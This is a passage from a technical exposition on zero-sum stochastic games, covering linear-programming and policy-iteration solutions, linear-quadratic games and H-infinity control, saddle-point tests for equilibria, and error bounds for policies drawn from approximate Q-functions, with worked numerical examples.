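Such close agreement is unusual. Scherrer remarks that policy iteration converges in very few iterations in practice, and that on random MDPs the number of iterations often grows more slowly than n. The bounds limit the worst case but are a poor guide to typical running times. Each iteration takes more computation than a sweep, though, because solving n linear equations takes on the order of n³ operations when the transition matrix has no special structure.

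### The linear program

The third method hands the problem to a general-purpose solver:

maximise Σ V(s)
subject to V(s) ≤ r_μ(s,b) + γ Σ P_μ(s'|s,b) V(s') for every state s and every action b of Min

Maximising the sum gives V_μ, even though the player is minimising, because the constraints bound V from above. Any V that meets them satisfies V ≤ HV. By monotonicity HV ≤ H(HV), and so on, and these functions converge to V_μ, so V is at most V_μ in every state. V_μ also meets the constraints, so it is the only V that attains the largest sum. By the same reasoning, weighting the states in the sum by any positive numbers would not change the answer. To find Max's counter policy against a fixed ν, we minimise the sum instead and require V(s) to be *at least* the right-hand side for each of Max's actions.

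For the running game the program is: maximise V(A) + V(C) subject to

- V(A) ≤ 9/4 + (3/8)V(C), from left;
- V(A) ≤ 1, from right;
- V(C) ≤ 1 + ½V(A).

The solution is again V(A) = 1 and V(C) = 3/2. The constraint for right holds with equality and the one for left holds with strict inequality, so right is the counter action.

Every linear program has a *dual*, a second linear program with the same optimal value. Here the dual minimizes the total cost Σ d(s,b) r_μ(s,b) over the discounted visit counts d(s,b), which are added up over one start in each state. Its constraints require the visits to a state to equal its one start plus γ times the visits that flow in from elsewhere. In the example, C has one visit, its own start, because Min never goes left. A has 1 + ½ × 1 = 3/2 visits, all followed by right. The total cost is 3/2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 5/2, which equals V(A) + V(C).

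The dual is the main reason to choose this method over value iteration and policy iteration. If Min faces a limit, such as a cap on the discounted number of times it may take a certain action, we can add it to the dual as one more linear constraint. The other two methods can't include such a constraint directly. However, the best policy under the limit may have to randomise, and it may depend on how we weight the starting states.

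The linear program is also closely related to policy iteration. The *simplex method*, the classic way of solving linear programs, moves from corner to corner of the feasible region. In the dual, each corner corresponds to a deterministic policy, and each move changes the action in one state. George Dantzig's rule chooses the change with the largest immediate improvement, while Howard's method changes the action in every state that can improve. Scherrer's iteration bound for Dantzig's rule is larger than the one for Howard's method by a factor of about n. But since only one action changes, we can update the values in about n² operations instead of n³, so the worst-case bounds on total operations are similar.

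### When γ is close to 1

All the iteration bounds grow without limit as γ approaches 1. In Scherrer's bound, the factor that multiplies m − n is 24 at γ = 0.9, 461 at 0.99 and 6,908 at 0.999. Some of this growth may come from the proofs, but not all of it. Scherrer cites an MDP by John Fearnley on which Howard's method needs exponentially many iterations without discounting, and later work that extended the example to discount factors near 1.

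Those examples need random transitions, but *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Zhong and Ye, 2026) gives deterministic ones. In these MDPs, each state has at most two actions, the policy encodes a binary number, and Howard's method goes through all the numbers in increasing order. Every MDP is the induced MDP of some game, for instance one where Max has only one action in each state, so the result also applies to counter policies.

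This result should matter little in practice. In Zhong and Ye's simplest version, each binary digit takes 118 states, so forcing 1,023 iterations takes 1,189 states. The discount factor γ also has to differ from 1 by less than 1/4ᴺ for N states, far less than ordinary computer arithmetic can represent. The result matters for theory because one can write down such a γ in a number of digits proportional to N, so a polynomial-time method would have to handle it.

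In *The simplex method is strongly polynomial for deterministic Markov decision processes* (2012), Post and Ye proved that Dantzig's rule needs at most on the order of n³m² log² n iterations when the MDP is deterministic, whatever the discount factor. Zhong and Ye explain the difference from Howard's method by how the switches are coordinated. Howard's method picks the best switch for each state as if the other states' actions stayed fixed, so the switches can work against each other. Dantzig's rule makes one switch and recomputes the values before making another. An induced MDP is deterministic when the game involves no chance and Max's policy never randomises, as when Min prepares for a program that always gives the same reply in the same position.

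For MDPs with chance, Ye's earlier interior-point method, which moves through the inside of the feasible region instead of along its edges, solves the linear program in time that grows only with the *logarithm* of 1/(1 − γ). *A New Complexity Result on Solving the Markov Decision Problem* (2002) gives the running time as on the order of n⁴(log 1/(1−γ) + log n) arithmetic operations. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.999 triples log 1/(1−γ) but multiplies Scherrer's factor by nearly 300.

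*The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) reports that OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for general linear programming on 24 November 2026. *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (Huiberts) explains that only weakly polynomial methods were known for the general problem before then. Applied to the program above, the new algorithm finds a counter policy in a number of operations that depends only on n and m, not on γ.

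The same release included the result that, for some linear programs, even the shortest route along edges between two corners has more than polynomially many steps, so no rule for choosing moves can make the traditional simplex method fast on every linear program. The programs that come from MDPs always have short routes, because one can turn any deterministic policy into any other by changing one state at a time, which takes at most n steps. This doesn't settle whether some rule can always find a short route without knowing the destination.

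All these bounds are polynomial in the number of states, but games such as chess have too many states to list. Such games require methods that learn from sampled play.

### Continuous control: linear-quadratic games

In many control problems, the state is a position or a speed and the actions are forces, so we can't sweep through a finite list of states. Some of these games can still be solved exactly. In a *linear-quadratic game*, the next state is a linear function of the current state and both players' actions, and the cost at each step is quadratic in them. If one player uses *linear feedback*, choosing actions proportional to the state, the other faces a single-agent linear-quadratic problem. The optimal value in that problem is a quadratic function of the state, so we only need to compute its coefficients, not a table of values.

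Take a single number x as the state, with

x' = x + u + w,  cost per step x² + u² − θw²

The minimiser is a controller that chooses u to keep x near zero without using much force. The maximiser is a disturbance that chooses w to push x away from zero, and it incurs a penalty of θw² at each step. The total cost is the undiscounted sum of the costs of all steps. This time we fix the minimiser's policy at u = −x/2 and look for the maximiser's counter policy.

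Substituting u gives x' = x/2 + w and a cost per step of (5/4)x² − θw². Suppose the value has the form px². The Bellman equation is then

px² = maximum over w of [ (5/4)x² − θw² + p(x/2 + w)² ]

The maximum exists only if p is less than θ, since otherwise the bracket grows without limit as w does. (At p = θ this is so unless x = 0.) Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives w = px / (2(θ − p)). Putting that back in leaves an equation for p alone:

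p = 5/4 + θp / (4(θ − p)), or 4p² − (3θ + 5)p + 5θ = 0

This is a *Riccati equation*, the linear-quadratic counterpart of the Bellman equation. For θ = 6 it becomes 4p² − 23p + 30 = 0, with roots 2 and 15/4. Value iteration, which applies the first form of the equation repeatedly starting from p = 0, gives 1.25, 1.64, 1.82, 1.90 and so on, converging to 2, so 2 is the correct root. The value is therefore 2x² and the response is w = x/4.

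We can check this directly. With w = x/4, the state shrinks by a factor of 3/4 at each step, and the cost per step is (5/4 − 6/16)x² = (7/8)x². The total is (7/8)x² / (1 − 9/16) = 2x². Without a disturbance, the controller's total cost would be (5/3)x². The minimiser's best feedback against a disturbance with θ = 6 is about −0.704x, which holds the cost to about 1.70x², about 0.30x² less than with u = −x/2.

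Unlike a finite discounted game, this game has unbounded rewards and no discounting, so its value can be infinite. The quadratic equation for p has real roots only if (9θ − 5)(θ − 5) ≥ 0, and no root gives a valid value when θ < 5. In that case, the maximiser can play w = x/2, which cancels the controller's effort and keeps the state constant. Each step then yields (5/4)x² − (θ/4)x², which is positive for any nonzero x, so the value is infinite from every state except zero.

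Value iteration also shows this. With θ = 4, the estimates of p start at 0, rise to 1.25, 1.70 and 1.99, and pass θ at the seventh step, after which the maximum over w no longer exists. At θ = 5, the value is 2.5x², but no counter policy attains it. The maximiser can get as close as desired by choosing w slightly smaller than x/2, but choosing w = x/2 gives a total of zero.

With several state variables, x' = Ax + Bu + Dw, the procedure is the same. Suppose the cost per step is xᵀQx + uᵀRu − θwᵀw and the fixed feedback is u = −Kx. Write F = A − BK for the dynamics that the maximiser faces. The value xᵀPx comes from the matrix Riccati equation

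P = Q + KᵀRK + FᵀPF + FᵀPD(θI − DᵀPD)⁻¹DᵀPF

and the response is w = (θI − DᵀPD)⁻¹DᵀPFx. The condition p < θ becomes the requirement that θI − DᵀPD be positive definite. As before, the smallest solution is the right one, and value iteration from P = 0 finds it if the value is finite.

Control engineers use this calculation to measure how well a controller withstands the worst disturbance. If the value px² is finite, then for *every* sequence of disturbances, starting from state x₀,

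Σ (x² + u²) ≤ p x₀² + θ Σ w²

If the system starts at x₀ = 0, the controller's total cost is at most θ times the total energy of the disturbance. The smallest θ for which this holds is the square of the controller's *H-infinity norm*, its worst-case amplification of disturbances. For u = −x/2, that θ is 5, so the norm is √5. A long, nearly constant push comes closest to this worst case. The goal of *H-infinity control* is to find the controller with the smallest norm. The feedback u = −x does better than u = −x/2 because it cancels each disturbance after one step. A push of size w then adds 2w² to the total cost, so the smallest θ drops from 5 to 2.

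*On the Value of Linear Quadratic Zero-sum Difference Games with Multiplicative Randomness* (Cai and Cao, 2023) studies such a game between controllers that steer a machine over a wireless network and attackers who inject false signals. The weight on the attackers' effort corresponds to θ, and the game has a value only if that weight is large enough. Most earlier work assumed that it was. Cai and Cao derive a condition that engineers can check, even when the wireless signal fades at random and the controllers temporarily lose control of the machine.

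## Checking a pair of policies with saddle-point conditions on Q-functions

Suppose we have a stationary policy for each player, perhaps from a learning algorithm, and want to know whether they form an equilibrium. We can check this with less work than solving both induced MDPs. We first compute the value of the pair by solving a linear system with one equation per state, then check whether either player could gain in any state by changing one action for one step. If no such change helps, no other policy does either, even one that changes many actions at once or uses memory.

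### The test

Let V be the value function of the pair (μ, ν), and let Q be the joint Q-function built from V. If Min plays b once in state s and both players otherwise follow their policies, the value is

Q_μ(s,b) = Σₐ μ(a|s) Q(s,a,b)

If Max plays a once instead, the value is

Q_ν(s,a) = Σ_b ν(b|s) Q(s,a,b)

The test has one half for each player:

- ν is a counter policy to μ exactly when Q_μ(s,b) ≥ V(s) for every state s and every action b of Min.
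- μ is a counter policy to ν exactly when Q_ν(s,a) ≤ V(s) for every state s and every action a of Max.

The pair is an equilibrium exactly when both halves of the saddle-point condition hold. In that case, the mixed strategies μ(s) and ν(s) form a saddle point of the matrix Q(s,·,·) in every state s.

To prove Min's half, average Max's action out of Q:

Q_μ(s,b) = r_μ(s,b) + γ Σ P_μ(s'|s,b) V(s')

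Q_μ(s,b) is the bracketed expression in the Bellman equation of the MDP that μ induces, so its minimum over b is HV(s). If Min draws b from ν(s), the average of Q_μ(s,b) is V(s), because Min is following ν. An average is never below its smallest term, so HV(s) ≤ V(s) for every pair of policies. Min's half of the test adds the opposite inequality, so it holds exactly when HV = V. The only solution to this equation is V_μ, the guarantee of μ. Min's half therefore holds exactly when V = V_μ, which means that ν is a counter policy to μ. The proof for Max's half is the same, with a maximum in place of the minimum.

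To check the saddle point, it is enough to test single actions. The expected payoff of a mix is the average of its actions' payoffs, weighted by their probabilities, so if no single action improves on V(s), no mix does.

The saddle-point form also connects the test to Shapley's theorem. If μ(s) and ν(s) form a saddle point of Q(s,·,·), then V(s) is the value of that matrix game. If this is true in every state, then TV = V, so V is the game value V*. The proof of Shapley's theorem went in the other direction, from V* to an equilibrium.

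Farina uses the same test to prove that discounted games with any number of players have stationary equilibria. The proof uses a map that adds each action's one-step gain, if it has one, to its probability and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, the map leaves some set of policies unchanged. Under these policies, in each state, at least one action that a player uses does no better than that player's average, so it has no gain. If any other action had a gain, rescaling would lower the first action's probability, and the policies would change. So no action has a gain, the test holds for every player, and the policies are best responses to each other.

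The test also describes the whole set of equilibrium policies. All equilibria share the value V*, and therefore the same Q*. A policy μ belongs to an equilibrium exactly when

Σₐ μ(a|s) Q*(s,a,b) ≥ V*(s)   for every s and b

These inequalities are linear in the probabilities μ(a|s), so if two policies satisfy them, the policy that averages their probabilities in each state does too. This is why the set of equilibria in a zero-sum game is convex, as Freihaut and colleagues remark. In the running game, let x be the probability that Max plays up at A. The inequalities at A are 4x ≥ 2 and 4(1 − x) ≥ 2, so x must be 1/2. At C, stopping is worth 1 and returning is worth 2, so Max must always return. Min's inequalities also allow only an even mix, so the game has exactly one equilibrium.

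### A pair that passes only one half

Let Max mix evenly at A and return at C, while Min always plays left. The values satisfy V(A) = ½(3 + ½V(C)) and V(C) = 1 + ½V(A), so both are 2. The joint Q-function at A is [[4,0],[0,4]].

We already know that "always left" is a counter policy to this μ. Min's half of the test confirms this because neither left nor right has a value below V(A).

Max's saddle-point condition fails because, when Min plays left, up is worth 4, which is more than V(A) = 2. Down is worth 0, so Max should play up.

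Here V equals the game value in both states and Q equals Q*, but the pair is not an equilibrium. So we have to compare the individual actions as well as check that the pair earns the game value.

### From one-step gains to the full gain

The one-step gain from up is 2, but a counter policy of Max earns 14/3 from A, which is 8/3 more than the pair's value. The total gain is larger because play moves to C after up and returns to A two steps later, where Max can gain 2 again. The gains add up to 2(1 + ¼ + 1/16 + …) = 8/3.

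This sum is a case of a general identity. Take any function V, build Q from it, and write

g(s,b) = Q_μ(s,b) − V(s)

for the extra amount that Min pays by choosing b in s. Then for every policy ν' of Min and every starting state s,

V(s; μ, ν') = V(s) + the expected discounted sum of g(sₜ,bₜ) along the play of μ and ν'

This follows from expanding g. At time t, g contributes the reward, minus V of the current state, plus γ times V of the next state. In the discounted sum, each γV term cancels the −V term one step later, leaving only the rewards and −V(s).

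The identity gives a second proof of Min's half. Let V be the value of the pair. If g is never negative, no policy of Min, even a history-dependent one, can achieve a value below V. If g(s,b) is negative for some s and b, switching to b in s strictly lowers the value at s, as in Howard's policy iteration.

The value is not a linear function of a policy's probabilities, so we might still worry about getting stuck, as happens in many optimization problems, at a policy that a large change would improve but no small change would. For example, if Min always plays left and Max plays up with probability x at A and returns at C, the value at A is 3.5x/(1 − x/4). This is 0 at x = 0, 2 at x = ½ and 14/3 at x = 1, so raising x from 0 to ½ gives Max only 3/7 of the gain from raising it to 1.

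*The Complexity of Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2022) proves a limit on how far the curve can bend. As a player shifts from one mix of actions to another in a single state, the value moves in only one direction. After a fraction θ of the shift, the value has made between (1 − γ)θ and θ/(1 − γ) of its full change. For θ = ½ and γ = ½, this range is ¼ to 1, which includes 3/7.

The paper gives an example in which the value rises and falls as a policy changes in several states at once. One-step checks are still enough, because the identity expresses the effect of a change of any size as a sum of one-step effects. The paper uses this by replacing each player with one copy per state. Each copy receives the original player's rewards but chooses actions only in its own state. An equilibrium among the copies is then an equilibrium of the original game.

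### Sign tests for turn-based games

In a turn-based game only one player acts in each state, so the test needs no averages. Hansen and colleagues state it as a condition on signs. The *modified cost* of an action a in state s is

r(s,a) − V(s) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s')

The modified cost is the same as the gain g. It is zero for every action that the two deterministic policies use. The pair is an equilibrium exactly when none of Min's actions has a negative modified cost and none of Max's has a positive one.

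For an example, let Max see Min's choice at A before acting. Max will then always match it, because a mismatch pays nothing and ends the game. That makes A effectively a state of Min's, where left pays 3 and leads to C, and right pays 4 and ends the game. C stays as it was. There are four pairs of deterministic policies:

| Min at A | Max at C | V(A) | V(C) | Modified cost of Min's other action | Modified cost of Max's other action |
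|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | stop | 7/2 | 1 | +1/2 | +7/4 |
| left | return | 14/3 | 10/3 | −2/3 | −7/3 |
| right | stop | 4 | 1 | −1/2 | +2 |
| right | return | 4 | 3 | +1/2 | −2 |

Only the last row has the correct sign in both columns, so it is the only equilibrium among the four. In the top row, Min's condition holds because left is the best reply to a Max who stops. But Max would rather return, and once Max returns, Min would rather play right. When Min plays right and Max stops, both players want to change.

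Each half of the sign test is also useful alone. Strategy iteration repeatedly computes counter policies, and the proof that its policies never get worse uses one half of the test.

Anderson, Darken and Hespanha (2025), in *Zero-sum turn games using Q-learning*, measure every value from the point of view of the player who is about to move. Both players then maximise the same Q-function. Let σ(s) be +1 if Max moves in s and −1 if Min does, and let r be the reward to the player who moves. With a discount factor added, their equation is

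Q(s,a) = expected value of [ r + γ σ(s) σ(s') max over a' of Q(s',a') ]

The product σ(s)σ(s') is −1 when the turn passes to the other player, whose gain is the mover's loss. It is +1 when the same player moves again, so the equation also covers games where a player makes several moves in a row. If Q solves the equation, any pair of policies that always picks an action that maximises Q in the current state is an equilibrium.

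In the example above, the solution at A is −4 for right and −3 − ½ × 3 = −4.5 for left, so Min picks right. At C, the solution is 1 for stop and 1 + ½ × 4 = 3 for return. These values match the last row of the table, with the sign reversed where Min moves.

Anderson and colleagues work without discounting, so their condition also requires the values of the states the players pass through to have an absolutely convergent sum, whatever policies the players use. A game with one state and one decision-maker shows what goes wrong without this requirement. Let Max choose between *wait*, which gives no reward and leaves the state unchanged, and *quit*, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the game. The equation for the value is V = max(1, V), and every number from 1 upwards solves it. With V = 5, waiting appears to be worth 5 and quitting 1, so Max waits forever and earns nothing. Even with the correct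 value V = 1, the two actions tie, so the equation doesn't rule out waiting.

The convergence requirement excludes all these solutions, because a player who waits forever adds the same positive number infinitely many times and the sum diverges. It also excludes the correct solution, even though quitting is optimal, so the condition is sufficient for an equilibrium but not necessary. A discount factor γ below 1 removes the difficulty. The equation becomes V = max(1, γV), its only solution is V = 1, and waiting is worth only γ.

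### When V is only a candidate

So far V has been the true value of the pair. Some algorithms instead search for the values and the policies at the same time, so V may be wrong while the search is running. Prasad, Prashanth and Bhatnagar (2014), in *Actor-Critic Algorithms for Learning Nash Equilibria in N-player General-Sum Games*, give conditions that cover this case for any number of players, each with a separate value function:

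1. In every state, no action of the player is worth more than the player's V(s).
2. Every action that the player uses with positive probability is worth exactly V(s).

Condition 1 alone shows very little. In the running game, suppose we set V = 8 at A and C. No reward exceeds 4, so no action of Max can be worth more than 4 + ½ × 8 = 8. Every pair of policies therefore satisfies Condition 1, and we learn only that Max can't earn more than 8. Condition 2 makes V the value the policies actually earn, because the average over the actions in use must then equal V(s).

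In a zero-sum game we can drop condition 2 if we use the same V for both players. Suppose that

Q_ν(s,a) ≤ V(s) ≤ Q_μ(s,b)   for all s, a and b

Averaging the left side over Max's mix and the right side over Min's gives the pair's expected payoff in the matrix Q(s,·,·) in both cases, so V(s) must equal that payoff. V is then the value of the pair, and the pair is an equilibrium.

Prasad and colleagues turn the conditions into an optimization problem. They minimize the sum, over all players and states, of the amount by which V(s) exceeds the average Q-value of the actions under the players' policies. When condition 1 holds, this sum is never negative, and it is zero only at an equilibrium. For two-player zero-sum games, they cite a result by Jerzy Filar and Koos Vrieze that every local minimum of a related problem is also a global one, so a descent algorithm can't get stuck at a suboptimal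 local minimum. This result no longer holds when the game isn't zero-sum.

Checking is still easy in those games, because for each player we solve a system of linear equations and compare actions. But *The Complexity of Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Stochastic Games* shows that computing even an approximate stationary equilibrium of a turn-based game with many players is PPAD-complete. PPAD-complete problems always have a solution, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding one.

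### How far a pair is from equilibrium

Computed values contain rounding errors, and learned policies are rarely exact, so in practice the inequalities will usually fail by a little. The sizes of the failures bound the distance from equilibrium. Take any function V, build Q from it, and suppose that in every state

- Max's best action against ν is worth at most V(s) + δ₁;
- Min's best action against μ is worth at least V(s) − δ₂.

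Then, from every starting state,

[what Max earns with a counter policy to ν] − [what Max earns when Min plays a counter policy to μ] ≤ (δ₁ + δ₂) / (1 − γ)

The left side is the exploitability of the pair. To prove the bound, we apply the identity to a counter policy of Min. Each g is at least −δ₂, so the discounted sum is at least −δ₂(1 + γ + γ² + …) = −δ₂/(1 − γ). The guarantee of μ is therefore at least V(s) − δ₂/(1 − γ). Similarly, Max can earn at most V(s) + δ₁/(1 − γ) against ν. Subtracting the first bound from the second cancels V(s), so we don't need to know how accurate V is.

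For example, suppose Max plays up with probability 3/4 at A and plays return at C, Min mixes evenly, and V = 2 in both states. The matrix at A is [[4,0],[0,4]].

- Against the even mix, up and down are both worth 2, and returning from C is worth 2. Max gains nothing, so δ₁ = 0.
- Against μ, left is worth ¾ × 4 = 3 and right is worth ¼ × 4 = 1. Min can save 1 at A and has no choice at C, so δ₂ = 1.

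The bound is (0 + 1)/(1 − ½) = 2. The true gap at A is 1, because a counter policy for Max earns 2 against the even mix and μ guarantees 1. The bound is twice as large because it allows for Min saving 1 at every step, but the action right ends the game, so Min saves 1 only once. If Min could save 1 at every step, the bound would be exact.

When V is the value of the pair, the gap is also at least as large as either player's best one-step gain, because a player can earn that gain by deviating once and then returning to the old policy. A positive one-step gain therefore always means that the pair is not an equilibrium. However, the gap can be much larger than the one-step gains if γ is close to 1. With γ = 0.99, one-step gains of 0.01 for each player are compatible with a gap of 2.

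The one-sided version of this bound appears in *The Complexity of Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Stochastic Games*. If a policy falls more than ε short of optimal in an MDP, then changing the policy in some single state gains more than (1 − γ)ε at that state.

*Last-iterate Convergence of Decentralized Optimistic Gradient Descent/Ascent* (2021) proves a version of this bound for V = V*. Each state has a gap between the values of the two players' best replies in the matrix Q*(s,·,·), and the gap in the whole game is at most 2/(1 − γ) times the largest of these. An algorithm that shrinks the gaps in all the matrices to zero therefore shrinks the exploitability to zero. In the example, the largest gap is 2 − 1 = 1, at A, so this bound is 4 instead of 2. The factor of 2 covers games where Max and Min can gain the most in different states and each of those gains is as large as the largest gap.

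Learning algorithms often control the average error over states instead of the largest one. *Learning Nash Equilibrium for General-Sum Markov Games from Batch Data* (2016) proves a bound based on such averages for any number of players. The bound uses two errors for each player's estimated values. One measures how far the estimates are from solving the Bellman equation for a best response, and the other measures how far they are from solving the linear equations for the current policies. If both errors are small, the estimates are close both to what a best response would earn and to what the player earns now, so the player has little to gain by changing policy.

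Sometimes we know only a range for each transition probability. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) checks a pair of policies in such games by building, for each player, an MDP in which that player looks for the most profitable deviation. The pair passes if neither player can gain more than ε under any transition probabilities within the ranges. The paper shows that it is enough to consider deterministic deviations, just as when the probabilities are known.

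### Why every state has to pass

The check should also cover states that don't occur when the two policies play each other, because a player who deviates may reach them, and the fixed policy may be weak there.

This example adds one action and one state to the running game. At A, Min can now also *swerve*, which gives zero reward and leads to a new state D, whatever Max does. At D, both players act at once, the payoffs are [[10,0],[0,10]], and the game ends. Under the policies to be checked, both players follow the old equilibrium at A and C. At D, Max always plays up and Min always plays left, so V(D) = 10.

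Starting from A, the pair visits only A and C before the game ends, and the test holds in both. But Max's policy guarantees only 0 from A, not 2, because Min can swerve at A and then play *right* at D, which gives Max 0. The test at A misses this because V(D) is calculated with Min playing *left* at D. Under that calculation, swerving is worth ½ × 10 = 5, which is worse for Min than V(A) = 2.

The test does fail at D, where right is worth 0 to Max and V(D) is 10. If both players mix evenly at D instead, V(D) is 5 and swerving is worth 2.5 at A. That is still more than 2, so Min has no reason to swerve, and the pair passes the test at every state.

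If play always starts from the same state, we can skip some states, but which ones depends on the half we're checking. Min's half has to hold in every state that Min can reach against μ using some policy, and Max's half in every state that Max can reach against ν. In the example, Min can reach D but Max can't, so only Min's half has to hold there.

Anderson and colleagues encountered this problem in games too large to explore fully. Suppose training has covered a set of states that the two learned policies never leave, and the equation for Q holds throughout this set. With a single decision-maker, Q then correctly gives the learned policy's return, even if a better policy exists. But in a two-player game, an opponent can take the game outside the set, so Q no longer gives a lower bound on the policy's return.

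The researchers demonstrated this in Atlatl, a war game on a hexagonal grid, using a scenario with about a billion states. After ordinary training, the red side's policy earned less than its Q-value against some of 16 hand-written opponents. They then added those opponents to training and continued until the set of visited states stopped growing and Q stopped changing. This took about 500,000 simulated games, which covered only a small fraction of the states. Each side's policy then earned at least its Q-value against all 16. The guarantee holds only for opponents that keep the game inside the explored set, so a new opponent could still exploit a weakness in states outside it.

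## Choosing a policy from an exact or approximate Q-function

Suppose we have Q*, the joint Q-function built from the game value V*. How we get a policy from it depends on whether the players move in turn or at the same time.

### Turn-based games: take the best action

In an MDP, picking an action with the highest Q*(s,a) in every state is optimal. The same rule works in a turn-based game, where Max picks the highest value in Max's states and Min picks the lowest in Min's. The resulting pair of policies passes the sign test for equilibria, and with γ below 1 the players can break ties however they like. Anderson and colleagues point out that players can apply the rule without knowing the rewards or transition probabilities. A player who has only V* needs to know both to compare actions.

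Min can also get an equilibrium policy by solving the MDP that Max's equilibrium policy induces. The value function of that MDP is V*, so Min's best action in s minimises r(s,b) + γ Σ P(s'|s,b) V*(s'), which is Q*(s,b). In a turn-based game, every counter policy to an equilibrium policy is therefore an equilibrium policy too.

### Simultaneous moves: solve the matrix game

When both players act at once, each of Max's actions has a row of values, one for each of Min's actions. In the running game, Q* at A is [[4,0],[0,4]]. Neither up nor down is the better single action for Max, since both have a highest entry of 4, a lowest entry of 0, and an average of 2 against Min's equilibrium mix. If Max always plays one of them, Min can choose the column where that action yields 0, so every deterministic choice at A guarantees Max only 0.

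Max has to solve the matrix game instead. Lagoudakis and Parr (2002), in *Value Function Approximation in Zero-Sum Markov Games*, write this as a linear program for each state. It chooses the probabilities x(a) and a number v:

maximise v
subject to Σₐ x(a) Q*(s,a,b) ≥ v for every action b of Min

The probabilities must also be non-negative and sum to 1. The solution at A is the even mix, with v = 2. Max can solve the program for a state when play reaches it, so Max never has to store a policy for the whole game.

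Solving the MDP induced by the opponent's equilibrium policy no longer works as a substitute. Suppose Min builds the MDP induced by Max's equilibrium policy and runs a solver on it. Left and right tie at A, so a solver that breaks ties by taking the first listed action will return "always left". That is a correct counter policy, but as we saw, a Max who notices can earn 14/3 against it instead of 2.

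A counter policy to Max's equilibrium policy μ* may not be Min's equilibrium policy, because several of Min's actions can tie for best. If Min had a unique best action against μ* in every state, the only counter policy would be Min's equilibrium policy, since that policy is itself a counter policy to μ*. But wherever Min's equilibrium policy mixes actions, those actions have equal value against μ*, so solving the MDP cannot determine the equilibrium probabilities.

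### What an error in Q costs

Usually we have only an estimate Q. Suppose that no entry of Q differs from Q* by more than ε, and let μ play, in each state, an optimal mix for Max in the matrix Q(s,·,·). The guarantee of μ is then at least

V*(s) − 2ε/(1 − γ)

from every state s. The proof charges ε twice and adds up the result over time:

1. Changing the entries of a matrix by at most ε changes its value by at most ε. The mix μ(s) therefore secures at least V*(s) − ε in the matrix Q(s,·,·).
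2. Against any action b, the average of Q* under μ(s) is at most ε below the average of Q. It is therefore at least V*(s) − 2ε.
3. Min can thus save at most 2ε per step relative to V*. By the identity that adds up one-step gains, the total saving is at most 2ε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = 2ε/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound allows a loss of 2, which is 200 times the error in Q. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, values can be as high as 100, so a loss of 2 may be tolerable, but in a game whose value is around 2, it could be the entire value.

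A loss this large can occur even with a single decision-maker. Suppose Max chooses between *work*, which gives a reward of 0.02, and *rest*, which gives 0, and both lead back to the same state. With γ = 0.99, working forever is worth 2, so Q* is 2 for work and 1.98 for rest. An estimate of 1.99 for both is off by only 0.01. But if Max always breaks the tie in favour of rest, Max loses 0.02 at every step, for a total discounted loss of 2.

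In most games, the policy loses less than the bound allows. In the running game, suppose Max ignores the future and uses the immediate rewards as Q. The largest error in Q is then 1, so the bound allows a loss of 4, more than the whole game value. The resulting policy plays up with probability 4/7 at A and loses 2/7 there. At C the two actions appear equal, and Max loses 1/7 by returning or 1 by stopping.

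*Feature-Based Q-Learning for Two-Player Stochastic Games* (Jia, Yang and Wang, 2019) proves the bound 2ε/(1 − γ) for turn-based games. In the proof, loss arises only in Max's states, where Max may pick an action up to 2ε worse than the best one. In Min's states a counter policy picks the best action, so the error in Q adds no loss. If turns strictly alternate, we can therefore tighten the bound to 2ε/(1 − γ²), which is about half as large when γ is close to 1.

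Lagoudakis and Parr treat simultaneous moves and start from a different quantity, the *Bellman residual* R. This is the largest change in any entry of Q when each entry is replaced with r(s,a,b) plus γ times the expected value of the matrix game at the next state. The guarantee of μ is within 2R/(1 − γ) of the game value. The proof relies on μ solving the matrix games of Q, so this update gives the same result whether Max re-optimises at the next state or sticks to μ. Q is therefore within R/(1 − γ) of both Q* and the Q-function that μ has against a counter policy.

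R and ε can be very different, even though the two formulas look alike. When γ = 0.99, Q can have a residual of 0.01 and an error of 1. The bound on the loss is then 200 if computed from ε, but only 2 if computed from R. The residual is always at most (1 + γ)ε, so the bound based on R is at most about twice as large as the one based on ε.

We can also compute R without knowing Q*, but only by going through every state. Lagoudakis and Parr call this essentially impossible for large games and describe their bound as motivation for using approximate values. For a small game, it is better to solve the MDP that μ induces and get the exact guarantee.

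They also tested approximate Q-functions on a flow-control problem. A router controls how fast jobs enter a buffer that holds up to 100, and a server controls how fast they leave. The Q-function used 16 parameters in place of about 400 separate values. After roughly 100 training episodes, the learned players did as well against an optimal opponent as optimal players do. This result is encouraging but shows little about the payoff the learned players guarantee against any opponent, since even the policy "always up" earns the full game value against an equilibrium opponent in the running example.

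### Estimates that err on the safe side

The factor 1/(1 − γ) arises because a good estimate of the value can come with a bad policy. We can avoid it by requiring the estimate and the policy to fit together. Let H be the half Bellman operator for a policy μ of Max, which uses μ for Max and the best action for Min. Suppose that

V(s) ≤ HV(s) in every state s

These are the constraints of the linear program for a counter policy, so μ guarantees at least V(s). If V is also within ε of V*, μ loses at most ε, regardless of the discount factor.

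In the example with work and rest, this check separates the two actions, which the Q-values could not do. Take V = 1.99. Resting gives 0.99 × 1.99 = 1.9701, which is below 1.99, so the condition fails. Working gives 0.02 + 1.9701 = 1.9901, so the condition holds, which proves that always working earns at least 1.99.

When the transition probabilities are unknown, Jia and colleagues estimate them from samples and subtract a margin for sampling error, so that the value estimates are, with high probability, no higher than the true values. They also ensure that a state's value estimate never falls from one iteration to the next. This lower bound helps only Max. Min needs an upper bound on the payments, so they solve the game a second time with the roles swapped, then take Max's policy from one run and Min's from the other.

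Combined with a variance-reduction technique, this improves their sample bound from order 1/(1 − γ)⁷ to order 1/(1 − γ)⁴, a factor of a million at γ = 0.99. Sidford and colleagues use the same kind of one-sided estimates for games with a finite table of states. Up to logarithmic factors, they need on the order of 1/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples per state and action, which is as few as an MDP requires.

### When an opponent can leave the explored states

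All these bounds require Q to be accurate, or at least safe, in every state. In a large game, training reaches only a small part of the state space. As we saw, Q can still predict a single decision-maker's return after such training, but an opponent can move the game into states that training didn't reach.

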